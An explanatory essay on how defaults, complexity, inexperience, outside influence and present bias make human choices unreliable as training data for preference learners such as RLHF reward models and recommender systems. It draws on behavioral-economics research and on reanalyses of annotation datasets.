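# Detecting and handling unreliable choices in the data AI systems learn preferences from

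## The five markers and the data preference learners use

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from records of what they chose. Streaming services and social networks learn from clicks and viewing time. Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better and train the chatbot to give more answers like the ones people pick. Both practices rely on an old assumption from economics that people's choices show what they prefer. The assumption often holds, but economists have found conditions under which it tends to fail, mostly by studying retirement plans, credit cards and investment funds. People who use AI products or rate their outputs often choose under similar conditions.

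Netflix turns autoplay on by default, so when one episode ends, the next begins after five seconds unless the viewer does something. The viewing history then contains a title, a time and a duration, just as it would if the viewer had pressed play, so we can't tell from these entries whether the viewer wanted another episode.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) gives some reason for doubt. The researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States and had a random half of them switch autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They watched about 21 minutes less per day than the other half, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. Before the experiment, 62% of all participants had expressed reluctance about content that plays automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. But 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and about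 half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often because they found it convenient. So autoplay caused some of the viewing, but the viewing history doesn't show which minutes it caused or whether the viewers would regret them.

The economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make a person's observed actions rational, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They see no reason to separate the two when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But the two may differ when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice probably reflects confusion about risk as well as what she wants from her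 savings.

### How choices become scores

A system that learns from choices needs a number for each option, and the usual way to get one from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score u and ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

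In training, the learner adjusts the scores in the formula to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) writes the standard data as triplets of a context, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the standard training objective as a plain sum with one term per triplet. The sum includes nothing about how a choice came about, and every comparison counts as equally informative.

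Suppose 100 people choose between options A and B, with A already ticked. Forty leave the tick in place without looking, and the other sixty read both options and split evenly. The data hold 70 choices of A and 30 of B. The best-fitting scores are therefore 0.85 apart, equivalent to a 70% preference for A, even though the people who compared the options showed no overall preference. Collecting a million more records under the same conditions would only reduce the uncertainty around the 70% estimate.

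Pukdee and colleagues give general mathematical support for this. They prove that when real comparisons do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, training converges on the version of the model closest to the choice frequencies in the data, with the most weight on the pairs that people compared most often. Those frequencies are revealed preference, and the proof does not connect them to anyone's interests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's other simplifying assumptions: preferences are never circular, a single number captures them, and it makes no difference which annotator answered. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Weighting every comparison equally is also a choice. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where one half means that the record carries no information about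 the true preference. The ordinary method is the case in which every weight equals 1.

For language models, the fitted scoring function is usually a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well, so they also train it toward whatever the reward model has learned from defaults or confusion.

### What the records contain

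Preference learners draw on three kinds of data, and each preserves different traces of the moment of choice.

Logged behaviour consists of clicks, watch time, accepted suggestions and other traces that people leave while using a product. A recent experiment on Netflix's recommendations, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), measured engagement by viewing hours, number of plays, days with at least one play and number of distinct titles. None of these measures comes from asking viewers a question. Logs are abundant, and they capture what people actually spend time on, which is an advantage over a survey. But viewing histories count all hours the same way, whatever the reason for watching. One participant in the autoplay study played *Pup Academy* for a dog, and several used Netflix to relax or fall asleep.

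A preference comparison records which of two outputs a person chose. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which drew on personal details about them. They saw the two answers side by side, marked on a five-point scale which they would rather receive, and could add a note. Most datasets keep less. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a record usually holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, with rankings, ratings or critiques in some cases. The book also warns that people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and the usual record has no field for any of these.

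Such traces can be informative when collected. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the two responses before choosing. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with one another, while going back and forth between the responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. This is a correlation, and difficult pairs may cause both the back-and-forth and the disagreement. Still, it suggests that reading behavior can show hesitation that the final choice doesn't record.

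Annotator judgments are ratings or labels from people whose task is to evaluate an output, for instance by scoring how harmful it is from 0 to 100. They overlap with comparisons, and Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, count picking the better of two AI responses as one form of annotation. The useful difference is that people making comparisons are often asked what they would like to receive, while people making judgments are asked how well an output meets a criterion, which they have to interpret. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They report that teams mostly judge quality by whether annotators agree, but agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right, since annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way.

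Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe three assumptions developers make when they train on such data (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method with a reward model). The assumptions are that each person has a preference about the output, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where people disagree. The researchers find these assumptions reasonable when one response is clearly better, but doubt them for questions about values, where a person may have no settled view before being asked.

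### The five markers

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions, or markers, that make a gap between revealed and normative preference more likely. A marker is a condition of the choice that an outsider can observe, at least in principle. It is a reason to suspect the choice but does not prove that the person chose badly.

Passivity, as in the autoplay case, means the outcome came about because the person left a default or a presented option in place. People may mean to switch but keep putting it off, because one more day of delay makes almost no difference. They may also read the default as advice from whoever set it. The economists' evidence comes from four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically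 and let them opt out. Workers' interests did not change with the enrolment method, so at least one of the methods must have produced many choices that were poor evidence of what people wanted.

The same four economists returned to the subject in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The gap in participation narrowed from 50 to 67 percentage points at six months to between 31 and 34 points after three years, so passivity fades, but slowly. Defaults also affected how much people saved. At one employer that raised the default contribution from 3% to 6% of pay, the share of employees contributing exactly 3% was 28% under the old default and 4% under the new one. An analyst who saw only the contribution records might have mistaken this difference for a change in how much employees wanted to save.

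Complexity means that the options are hard to understand or compare. It leads people to delay, which leaves more of them with the default, and it pushes people towards the simplest option. It also makes choices more random, because people misjudge what a complicated option is worth. In a study that Beshears and colleagues cite, participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for each additional ten funds on the menu. This figure is only suggestive, because plans with long menus may differ from other plans in other ways. Two firms provided a better test by offering non-participants a single ready-made combination of contribution rate and investments. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though the full menu stayed available.

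Complexity adds both noise and bias to choices, and the two affect a preference learner very differently. Noise makes choices more random. It pulls the Bradley-Terry scores of two options closer together but leaves the better one ahead, so more data improves the estimate of which one that is. Bias pushes choices in one direction. If annotators favour the simpler of two answers because they cannot follow the other, extra comparisons reinforce the mistake.

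Inexperience means that the person has had little feedback on choices of this kind. A child can learn to be careful with hot food after burning their mouth, but nobody gets to retire several times and adjust. The economists cite credit card data showing that new account holders paid four times as much in fees as holders with at least four years of feedback. Few of the new holders paid $30 late fees because they preferred to. The underlying study, *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, found that monthly fees fell by 75% over an account's first three years, and that the effect of learning faded by about 10% a month without new reminders.

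In a later study, *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) followed about a quarter of a million newly opened cards in the United Kingdom. Late fees again dropped steeply in the first months, but the whole decline came from people who set up automatic payments after missing a due date. Those who kept paying by hand went on incurring fees at the same rate as before, around 20% a month. Setting up an automatic payment may count as learning, as the paper's referees pointed out, and the American data came from a time before such payments were widespread there. Still, the British result shows that when experience is used as a marker, an average improvement can hide many people who don't improve, because length of use shows only how many chances a person has had to learn.

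The economists' fourth condition is third-party marketing. Funds that track the S&P 500 share index sell essentially the same product, yet their fees differ by a factor of about ten, and differences in customer service do not explain the spread. Beshears and colleagues say branding partly explains investors' willingness to pay. For data about AI systems, the category needs widening to third-party influence, which covers anyone with an interest in the outcome who shaped the choice, such as a seller who plants reviews or the platform whose interface collects the data. Of the five markers, this one gives the weakest grounds for inferring that a choice was mistaken. Some people prefer Pepsi in blind tastings and enjoy Coke more when they drink it from a Coke bottle. The economists are not sure that this is a mistake, and who gets to decide that is itself disputed.

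The fifth condition covers choices spread over time. Many people give extra weight to immediate rewards, a tendency known as present bias. They plan to save, exercise or go to bed early, then reverse the plan when the time comes. The plan and the act reveal different preferences, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone which one should count.

### Two meanings of temporal inconsistency

Researchers who work on annotation also speak of inconsistency over time, but they usually mean test-retest instability, in which the same person gives different answers to the same item on different occasions. This change doesn't involve a reward getting closer between the two sessions or the person abandoning a plan.

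*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, and the scale allowed ties, so a changed answer was not necessarily a full reversal. The researchers still thought the weak preferences were too unstable to use, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

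Annotation is not always this unstable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again, in reversed order, after a substantial delay. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Judging how similar two texts are is plausibly easier than deciding which one you prefer, and the contrast suggests that stability depends heavily on the question.

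The two meanings need to be kept apart because a test for one can miss the other. Someone who resolves every morning to stop after one episode and watches four every night is stable in both the resolution and the behavior, so repeating an item under the same conditions would never expose the conflict between them. Conversely, an annotator with no view about a pair of answers may change their choice between sessions without being tempted by anything. A stable judgment can also be unsound. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and who will pass any retest while measuring something other than what the developer intended. They add that most datasets do not allow even a retest, since the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

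### Getting from choices to interests

After showing where choices mislead, Beshears and colleagues propose six ways to estimate normative preferences. In structural estimation, researchers fit a model of behaviour that includes people's mistakes, then state which parts of the fitted model should count as the person's interests. With active decisions, they remove the default so that people have to choose. Asymptotic choice gives more weight to what people do after long experience, and aggregation averages many people's choices. For self-reports, researchers ask people what they want. The informed preferences approach gives extra weight to experts without a conflict of interest and to choosers with real training in the subject.

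The authors consider none of the six ideal and want them used together. Active decisions perhaps have the cleanest evidence. One large employer stopped requiring an explicit decision and let employees sign up when they liked. Participation three months after hiring had been 28 percentage points higher under the required decision, and employees under the sign-up system took two and a half years to reach the same level. Self-reports have an obvious weakness, which is that people may not do what they say. In a survey at one firm, 24% of employees planned to start saving more soon and 3% did so. The authors treat such gaps as information about where behaviour and goals differ, and think a good model should explain both.

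Standard preference learning already uses one of the six remedies, aggregation, when it fits a single set of scores to thousands of people's comparisons. According to the economists, aggregation works if errors average out to roughly zero. Their example of an error that doesn't average out is employer stock, because so many workers make the same mistake. The other five remedies need information that the bare triplet lacks, such as a record of the default, the chooser's experience or what the chooser said about the choice.

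Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues applied the economists' distinction to algorithms in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023). They argue that designers train systems on behaviour as if it showed what users rationally prefer, so the systems absorb habits, impulses and the effects of context. An algorithm would infer that people like to save if it were trained on workers whose savings come out of future raises, and the opposite if it were trained on workers whose savings come out of today's pay. They also cite Netflix users, who tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow shows that the service recommends.

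They propose auditing algorithms for the kind of behaviour behind each prediction and labelling that behaviour accordingly, so that the data distinguish deliberate choices from reflexes. Their example is an audit of Facebook. An algorithm trained on the posts people consumed in their news feed, which is fairly automatic behaviour, showed more bias against out-groups than one trained on whom they had added as friends, which takes more thought. The comparison supports the idea that the origin of a choice affects what a system learns from it. However, it classifies whole categories of behaviour rather than single choices, so a friend added on a whim still counts as a deliberate choice. They think replacing behaviour with surveys would not solve the problem, because people often cannot explain why they chose as they did. They regard experiments as the best test of whether a habit reflects a preference,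 and cite one in which Facebook users accepted payment to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards those users spent 22% less time on the site than before and reported higher well-being.

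## What choices alone can show about their own reliability

Most of the economists' remedies need information that preference datasets leave out, and collecting more choices does not make up for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone, in any quantity, cannot separate what a person wants from the mistakes the person makes in pursuing it. Some assumption about human error has to come from outside the data, and other theorists have worked out how much can be inferred from fairly weak assumptions.

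### One record, opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a value to every action in every situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, carelessness and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour. To give the observer the best possible chance, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

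Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. Such a planner is implausible, but more plausible ones cause the same problem.

Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers in 80 comparisons out of 100. Let g be the gap between the answers in terms of what the annotator wants, positive if the longer one is better. Let b be a pull towards longer answers that has nothing to do with what the annotator wants, perhaps because length looks like effort. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

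P(longer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + b)))

and it predicts 80% whenever g and b add up to 1.39. If we assume there is no pull, g is 1.39, and the annotator likes long answers but sometimes slips. If b is 1.39, the annotator has no preference at all. And if b is 2, then g is −0.61, which means that without the pull the annotator would pick the shorter answer about 65% of the time. Another million comparisons would pin down the sum and tell us nothing about how it divides.

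Choosing the simplest explanation, which might seem to be the one without a pull, does not reliably show what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. If we take any explanation of a person's behaviour, reverse the sign of the reward function, and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer, but the person now wants the reverse of what the original explanation implied. In the example, this would be an annotator who prefers short answers by 1.39 and has a habit of picking the answer they like less.

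The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants exactly whatever they do at the moment they do it, and so never makes a mistake. Programs for both are barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation needs far more detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper argues, but does not prove, that a realistic explanation will therefore be more complex. If so, a learner that looks for simplicity may well settle on the explanation in which nobody errs, which only restates the revealed preference.

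The theorem does not hold for every programming language. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design one in which the right explanation happened to be short. The theorem covers languages in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. In practice, the assumptions one is willing to make matter more. Hardly anyone believes that annotators systematically pick what they like less, and ruling that out removes the mirror-image explanation. The paper points out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. But assuming that annotators don't systematically pick what they like less does not rule out a bias towards long answers.

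Economists face the same difficulty. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, call it the circularity trap. Analysts define a biased choice as one that conflicts with true preferences, but then infer true preferences from the unbiased choices. In their example, a man orders lunch a week ahead, and whether he picks a sandwich or a salad may depend on whether he orders at 1 pm, after eating, or at 4 pm, when he is hungry. Hunger might cloud his judgment or focus his attention, and his orders are consistent with both explanations. Bernheim and Taubinsky conclude that identifying bias generally requires evidence from outside the choices, and they would look for signs that people misunderstood their options.

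### Ranking only what never conflicts

A cautious way to use inconsistent choices is to keep only the comparisons that a person makes consistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a relation of this kind, called unambiguous choice. Roughly, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The relation never overrules a choice, because a single choice of y when x is available removes the ranking of x over y. Of all the criteria that never overrule a choice, it ranks the most pairs of options.

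Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, add the condition that x can rank above y only if the person has chosen x at least once when y was available. Without it, two options that nobody ever picked would each rank above the other. In their example, someone chooses x over y, x from a menu of x, y and z, and x over a, but then chooses a from a menu of x, y and a. So x ranks above y and z, and a ranks above y. But x and a have each been chosen once when both were available, so the relation does not rank them, and an adviser who relied on it could not recommend either over the other.

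The relation could therefore leave many pairs unranked, and critics expected it to. Bouacida and Martin checked this with two datasets. In a laboratory experiment, 102 students chose among plans that paid 48 euros on different schedules. Of these students, 54 made inconsistent choices, and for them the relation still ranked 80% of the pairs on average. The other dataset covered ten years of grocery shopping by 1,193 people who lived alone. All of them were inconsistent at some point, yet the relation ranked 99.2% of the pairs of shopping baskets. For 19% of the shoppers, however, the rankings formed a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. The theory rules out cycles only when we observe choices from every possible menu. An earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* reports that the relation would offer no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns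 of choice. Its success therefore depends on how people choose, and these students and shoppers were inconsistent in fairly limited ways.

Preference datasets would be a harder case. An annotator who judges each pair once cannot contradict themselves on it, so the relation only repeats the recorded choice. If the annotator judges each pair many times, noise starts to remove rankings. Someone who picks the better answer 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so the relation would probably leave the pair unranked after ten rounds. Repetition makes Bradley-Terry scores more precise, but it can only remove this relation's rankings of pairs already compared. The relation suits data in which contradictions are rare and each one is meaningful.

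### When two choices expose a mistake

A relation that never overrules choice also cannot reveal a mistake that someone makes every time. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, illustrate this with a man deciding whether to drink. Alcohol is worth 1 to him and being drunk lowers his welfare by 2, so he ends up at −1 if he drinks and 0 if he abstains. But he decides as if drinking had no effect on whether he is drunk, so a drink always looks better by 1 and he drinks whenever he can. His choices are consistent, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation would rank drinking above abstaining.

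Dalton and Ghosal show that choices can sometimes reveal such a mistake if we see the same person choose in two situations. In one, a smoker picks between a restaurant where nobody smokes and a restaurant only for smokers. In the other, he sits in a restaurant that allows both and decides whether to smoke. Suppose he picks the smoke-free restaurant but smokes in the mixed one. In the model, a person either considers how an action will change their state of mind or ignores this effect. Someone who decided the same way both times would choose the same thing both times. The smoker must therefore have ignored the effect once, and that choice left him worse off.

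The conditions are demanding, as the paper acknowledges. We need both choices from the same person, with the same underlying preferences, and we have to assume that people decide in one of these two ways. Even then, we can't tell which of the two conflicting choices was the mistake without a further assumption, such as that people think more clearly when they pick the restaurant than when they are sitting in it. Agreement between the two choices is little evidence that they are reliable, because someone who ignores the consequences both times will also choose consistently.

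People's choices can also conflict without any mistake if they care about the act of choosing. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a woman who always splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she does not want to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. She would be delighted if someone else gave her all of it. Similarly, a smoker might enjoy resisting temptation, or hate having to, so a dinner without a cigarette would be a different experience in each of the two restaurants.

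A streaming service could run a version of this test by asking viewers in the afternoon whether they want to watch one episode that evening or four, then comparing their answers with what they choose later, when both are possible. Ordinary viewing logs contain only the evening choice.

### Recovering preferences from a varied frame

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, learn more from choices by studying a population instead of one person. They need only one choice from each person, provided the frame varies between people. A frame is a feature of the presentation, such as order or default, that should not affect what people choose.

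Suppose a developer asks 2,000 annotators to choose between answers A and B, and a coin toss decides which answer each annotator sees first. Of those who see A first, 70% choose A (Y1), compared with 50% of those who see B first (Y0). Each annotator judges the pair only once, so the developer cannot tell which annotators the order swayed.

Anyone who chooses A when B comes first has gone against the frame. If the order only ever pulls people towards the first answer, these annotators would also have chosen A had it come first, so 50% of annotators choose A in either order. By the same reasoning, the 30% who choose B when A comes first would choose B in either order. The coin toss makes the two groups alike, which lets us add the shares: 80% of annotators are consistent choosers, and the other 20% take whichever answer comes first. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is

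Y0 / (Y0 + 1 − Y1) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.625

Pooling all 2,000 choices would have given 60%. The formula removes the effect of annotators who choose by order. Randomising the order keeps either answer from gaining an overall advantage, but these annotators still split evenly between A and B, which pulls the pooled figure towards 50%.

The estimate needs a fair amount of data. The standard error in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) implies a 95% margin of about 2.7 percentage points around the 62.5% with 1,000 annotators in each order, and about 8.4 points with 100 in each. Preference datasets usually have only a few judgments of each pair, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs, such as all those with one long answer and one short one.

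The calculation also rests on four assumptions. The order must not affect which answer people prefer, only which one they pick. Which order people see must be unrelated to how they would choose, which the coin toss ensures. Anyone who would choose the same answer in both orders must prefer that answer. Finally, nobody may choose A only when B comes first.

This last condition, which Goldin and Reck call frame monotonicity, is easy to believe for defaults but harder to believe for display order, because some readers may favour the answer they read last. If some do, the formula gives a lower limit, and at least 62.5% of the consistent choosers prefer A. A developer cannot test this condition directly when each person chooses once, but can catch some failures by checking whether any group of annotators chooses A less often when A comes first.

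### Why consistent choosers may differ from the rest

The 62.5% figure covers only the consistent choosers. In the whole population, 50% prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the preferences of the remaining 20% cannot be determined from the data. A's true share therefore lies between 50% and 70%. Without frame monotonicity, the range widens to between 20% and 100%, and a majority of annotators could prefer B even though A won at least half of the choices in both orders.

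To apply the 62.5% figure to everyone, we have to assume that people who follow the order have the same tastes as people who don't. Goldin and Reck give two reasons to doubt this. Some people may be more attentive, perhaps because of education or experience, and education may also affect what they like. Or people may make an effort only when the choice matters to them, so those with strong preferences would be consistent more often. In the annotation task, the annotators who ignore the order might be the ones who know the subject, and they might prefer A because they noticed an error in B.

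A large American insurance and health care firm changed its pension plan in 1998. When employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined. When the firm enrolled them unless they objected, 85.9% did. If nobody would go against the default under both rules, then 49.1% of employees would join under either rule and 14.1% would stay out under either. These consistent choosers made up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them preferred to join. When employees were grouped by pay, age, sex and race, groups with a higher share of consistent choosers also had a stronger preference for joining, which suggests that the inconsistent employees were less keen. Adjusting for those characteristics gives an estimate that 75.0% of the whole workforce preferred to join. A model in which people follow the default only because the decision matters little to them gives 69.2%. Both estimates use the same choices but make different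 assumptions about why people follow defaults.

A developer can learn about the inconsistent group by making some of its members consistent. Suppose the developer removes a time limit for a random half of the annotators. In that half, A's share is 65% when A comes first and 55% when B does. This means 90% of annotators now choose consistently instead of 80%, and 55% consistently choose A instead of 50%. So half of the newly consistent annotators prefer A, compared with 62.5% of those who were consistent under the time limit. Goldin and Reck call a change like this a decision quality instrument and suggest varying time pressure, distraction or the complexity of the choice. The method works only if the change makes nobody less consistent and doesn't alter anyone's preferences. Even then, it gives no direct evidence about the preferences of the 10% who still follow the order.

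Some people would estimate preferences only for the consistent choosers. If people whose choices depend on the order of the options have no real preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues suspect of many annotators asked about values, there is nothing to estimate for them. Goldin and Reck mention this position without adopting it.

### Telling noise from bias

More data corrects for noise but not for bias, so a developer needs to know which of the two a marker of unreliability indicates. Defaults, outside influence and immediate rewards bias choices, usually in a predictable direction. Complexity and inexperience can cause either noise or bias.

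Goldin and Reck's formula handles bias from the frame, such as the order in which answers appear, but barely detects noise. If 60% of annotators always choose A and the other 40% toss a coin, A wins 80% of the choices in both orders. The formula then gives 100% consistent choosers, of whom 80% prefer A, although everyone who has a preference prefers A. It counts the coin-tossers as consistent because random choices, unlike choices swayed by the order, leave A's average share unchanged when the answers swap places.

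To find the noise, the developer has to ask the same annotators again. Suppose they all return and see the pair in the opposite order. Those who change their answer have picked the same position both times. Pure noise should lead as many annotators to pick the first position twice as the second position twice, while a bias towards the first answer should lead more of them to pick the first position twice. In the original example, A's share differs by 20 percentage points between the orders, so the share of annotators who pick the first position twice must be 20 points higher than the share who pick the second twice. If those shares are 20% and zero, there is no sign of noise. If they are 28% and 8%, some annotators are choosing at random or favouring the last answer they read. Only 64% then chose the same answer twice, and some of those did so by luck.

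Repeating a question can make choices look more reliable than they are, because people may remember their earlier answer or try to appear consistent. Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which someone sees two frames can also affect what they choose. A delay between sessions makes people less likely to remember their earlier answer, but it also gives them time to change their minds for good reasons.

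Swapping the order of the answers or repeating the question does not reveal a bias that is present every time. An annotator who is drawn to long answers for no good reason will choose them whether they come first or second, and will choose them again next week. Goldin and Reck make the same point with an example about money. When planning calmly, a person values 100 dollars next year at 95 dollars today, but at only 66.50 dollars when the alternative is cash in hand. Offered 80 dollars now or 100 next year, this person takes the 80 whichever option is the default. The formula would count them as consistently preferring the 80 dollars, although by their own long-term view they prefer the 100.

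### What each marker needs

Passivity, or accepting the default, is the easiest marker of unreliable choices to work with, provided that the default varies and its assignment is unrelated to the chooser's tastes. Even if everyone has the same default, rejecting it is informative. Stopping autoplay, for example, is good evidence of what a viewer wanted, while letting it run is ambiguous.

A developer needs to measure the complexity of a question without relying on the answers. The length of the texts, the number of options and the technical knowledge needed to answer are safer measures than disagreement between annotators, because the developer can record them all before anyone chooses. People also disagree about easy questions when their tastes differ, so a filter based on disagreement would treat minority tastes as confusion.

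Detecting inexperience requires a history that links one person's choices over time and shows what feedback they received. Comparing new users with long-standing ones is a poor substitute, because people who were unhappy with their early choices may have left. A long history also does not guarantee that someone has learned, as the British credit card data showed.

Third-party influence can't be detected from a record of only options and choices. A person who picks an answer because a seller promoted it produces the same entry as a person who picks it on its merits. To reveal the influence, the record must also include who shaped the choice and what they stood to gain. Measuring the effect also requires comparable choices made without the influence. Even with these data, the formula applies only if the influence is a frame. If it makes the option itself more enjoyable, as the Coke bottle did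 for some drinkers, it has changed what people prefer, and the first of the four assumptions fails.

Detecting present bias requires posing the same choice at different delays before the reward. Goldin and Reck treat the delay as a frame. Some people choose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one when the earlier payment is immediate, and others choose when both payments are still in the future. People who choose the same way at both delays reveal a preference. For the rest, someone still has to decide whether to count the choice made in advance or the one made when the earlier payment is immediate.

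## Unreliable judgments in existing preference datasets

Few preference datasets repeat questions or vary their framing on purpose, so anyone checking old data has to look for places where this happened by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two collections of ratings for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once, and found many large differences. They argue that developers often train on responses that do not reflect preferences at all. Some of their examples are hard to explain in any other way, but their headline percentages also include differences that a careful rater should produce.

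### Similar prompts, different scores

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in many countries that concentrates on controversial subjects. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then computed how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In PRISM they kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9. In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the score changes in each dataset. By this definition,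 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. The researchers matched PRISM pairs on the prompt, and the person had also seen the same response in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In most of the others, people gave different scores to different answers, as the task asks them to. The size of the pool is also unclear. An appendix counts 43,933 pairs at the same threshold, of which 55% differ by 15 points or more. If that larger pool also mixes different answers to the same prompt, much of the 55% may reflect people preferring one answer to another.

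The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because it comes from seven pairs of prompts and the researchers themselves judged that four of them differ in meaning. In one of these four, the milder prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils. People rated them 28 and 51 on average, in the order the researchers expected. Going by the appendix's definitions, in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases a person scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

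The remaining three pairs make a better test, because each asks for the same thing in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Differences this large were more common for the reactor prompts (24%) and two prompts about finding weaknesses in software (22%) than for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Technical language may explain this, which would fit with complexity being a marker of unreliable judgments. But the Goldman Sachs questions averaged only 6 points, so their scores had little room to differ.

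The averages also help separate noise from bias. The two software prompts averaged 48 and 49, so people who rated one wording much higher were balanced by people who did the reverse. Averaging over many raters would remove this inconsistency. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so one wording pushed ratings up, and adding raters would not remove the gap. Calling this gap bias assumes that the two wordings are equivalent, which a single researcher decided and someone who knows reactors might dispute.

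### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, and sorted them into four types based on what they thought had caused the score to change.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example of scores from one person | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
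| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, depending on what they notice | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

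The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude after finding in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later survey researchers found that results change a lot when people can answer "I don't know", an option most annotation tasks do not offer.

The 57% in the table is the share of non-attitudes among these 44 pairs, not among all ratings in PRISM. The researchers selected the pairs because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they don't report how many identical items received similar scores both times. The pairs are also not independent, since the three scores for "Hello" can form three pairs.

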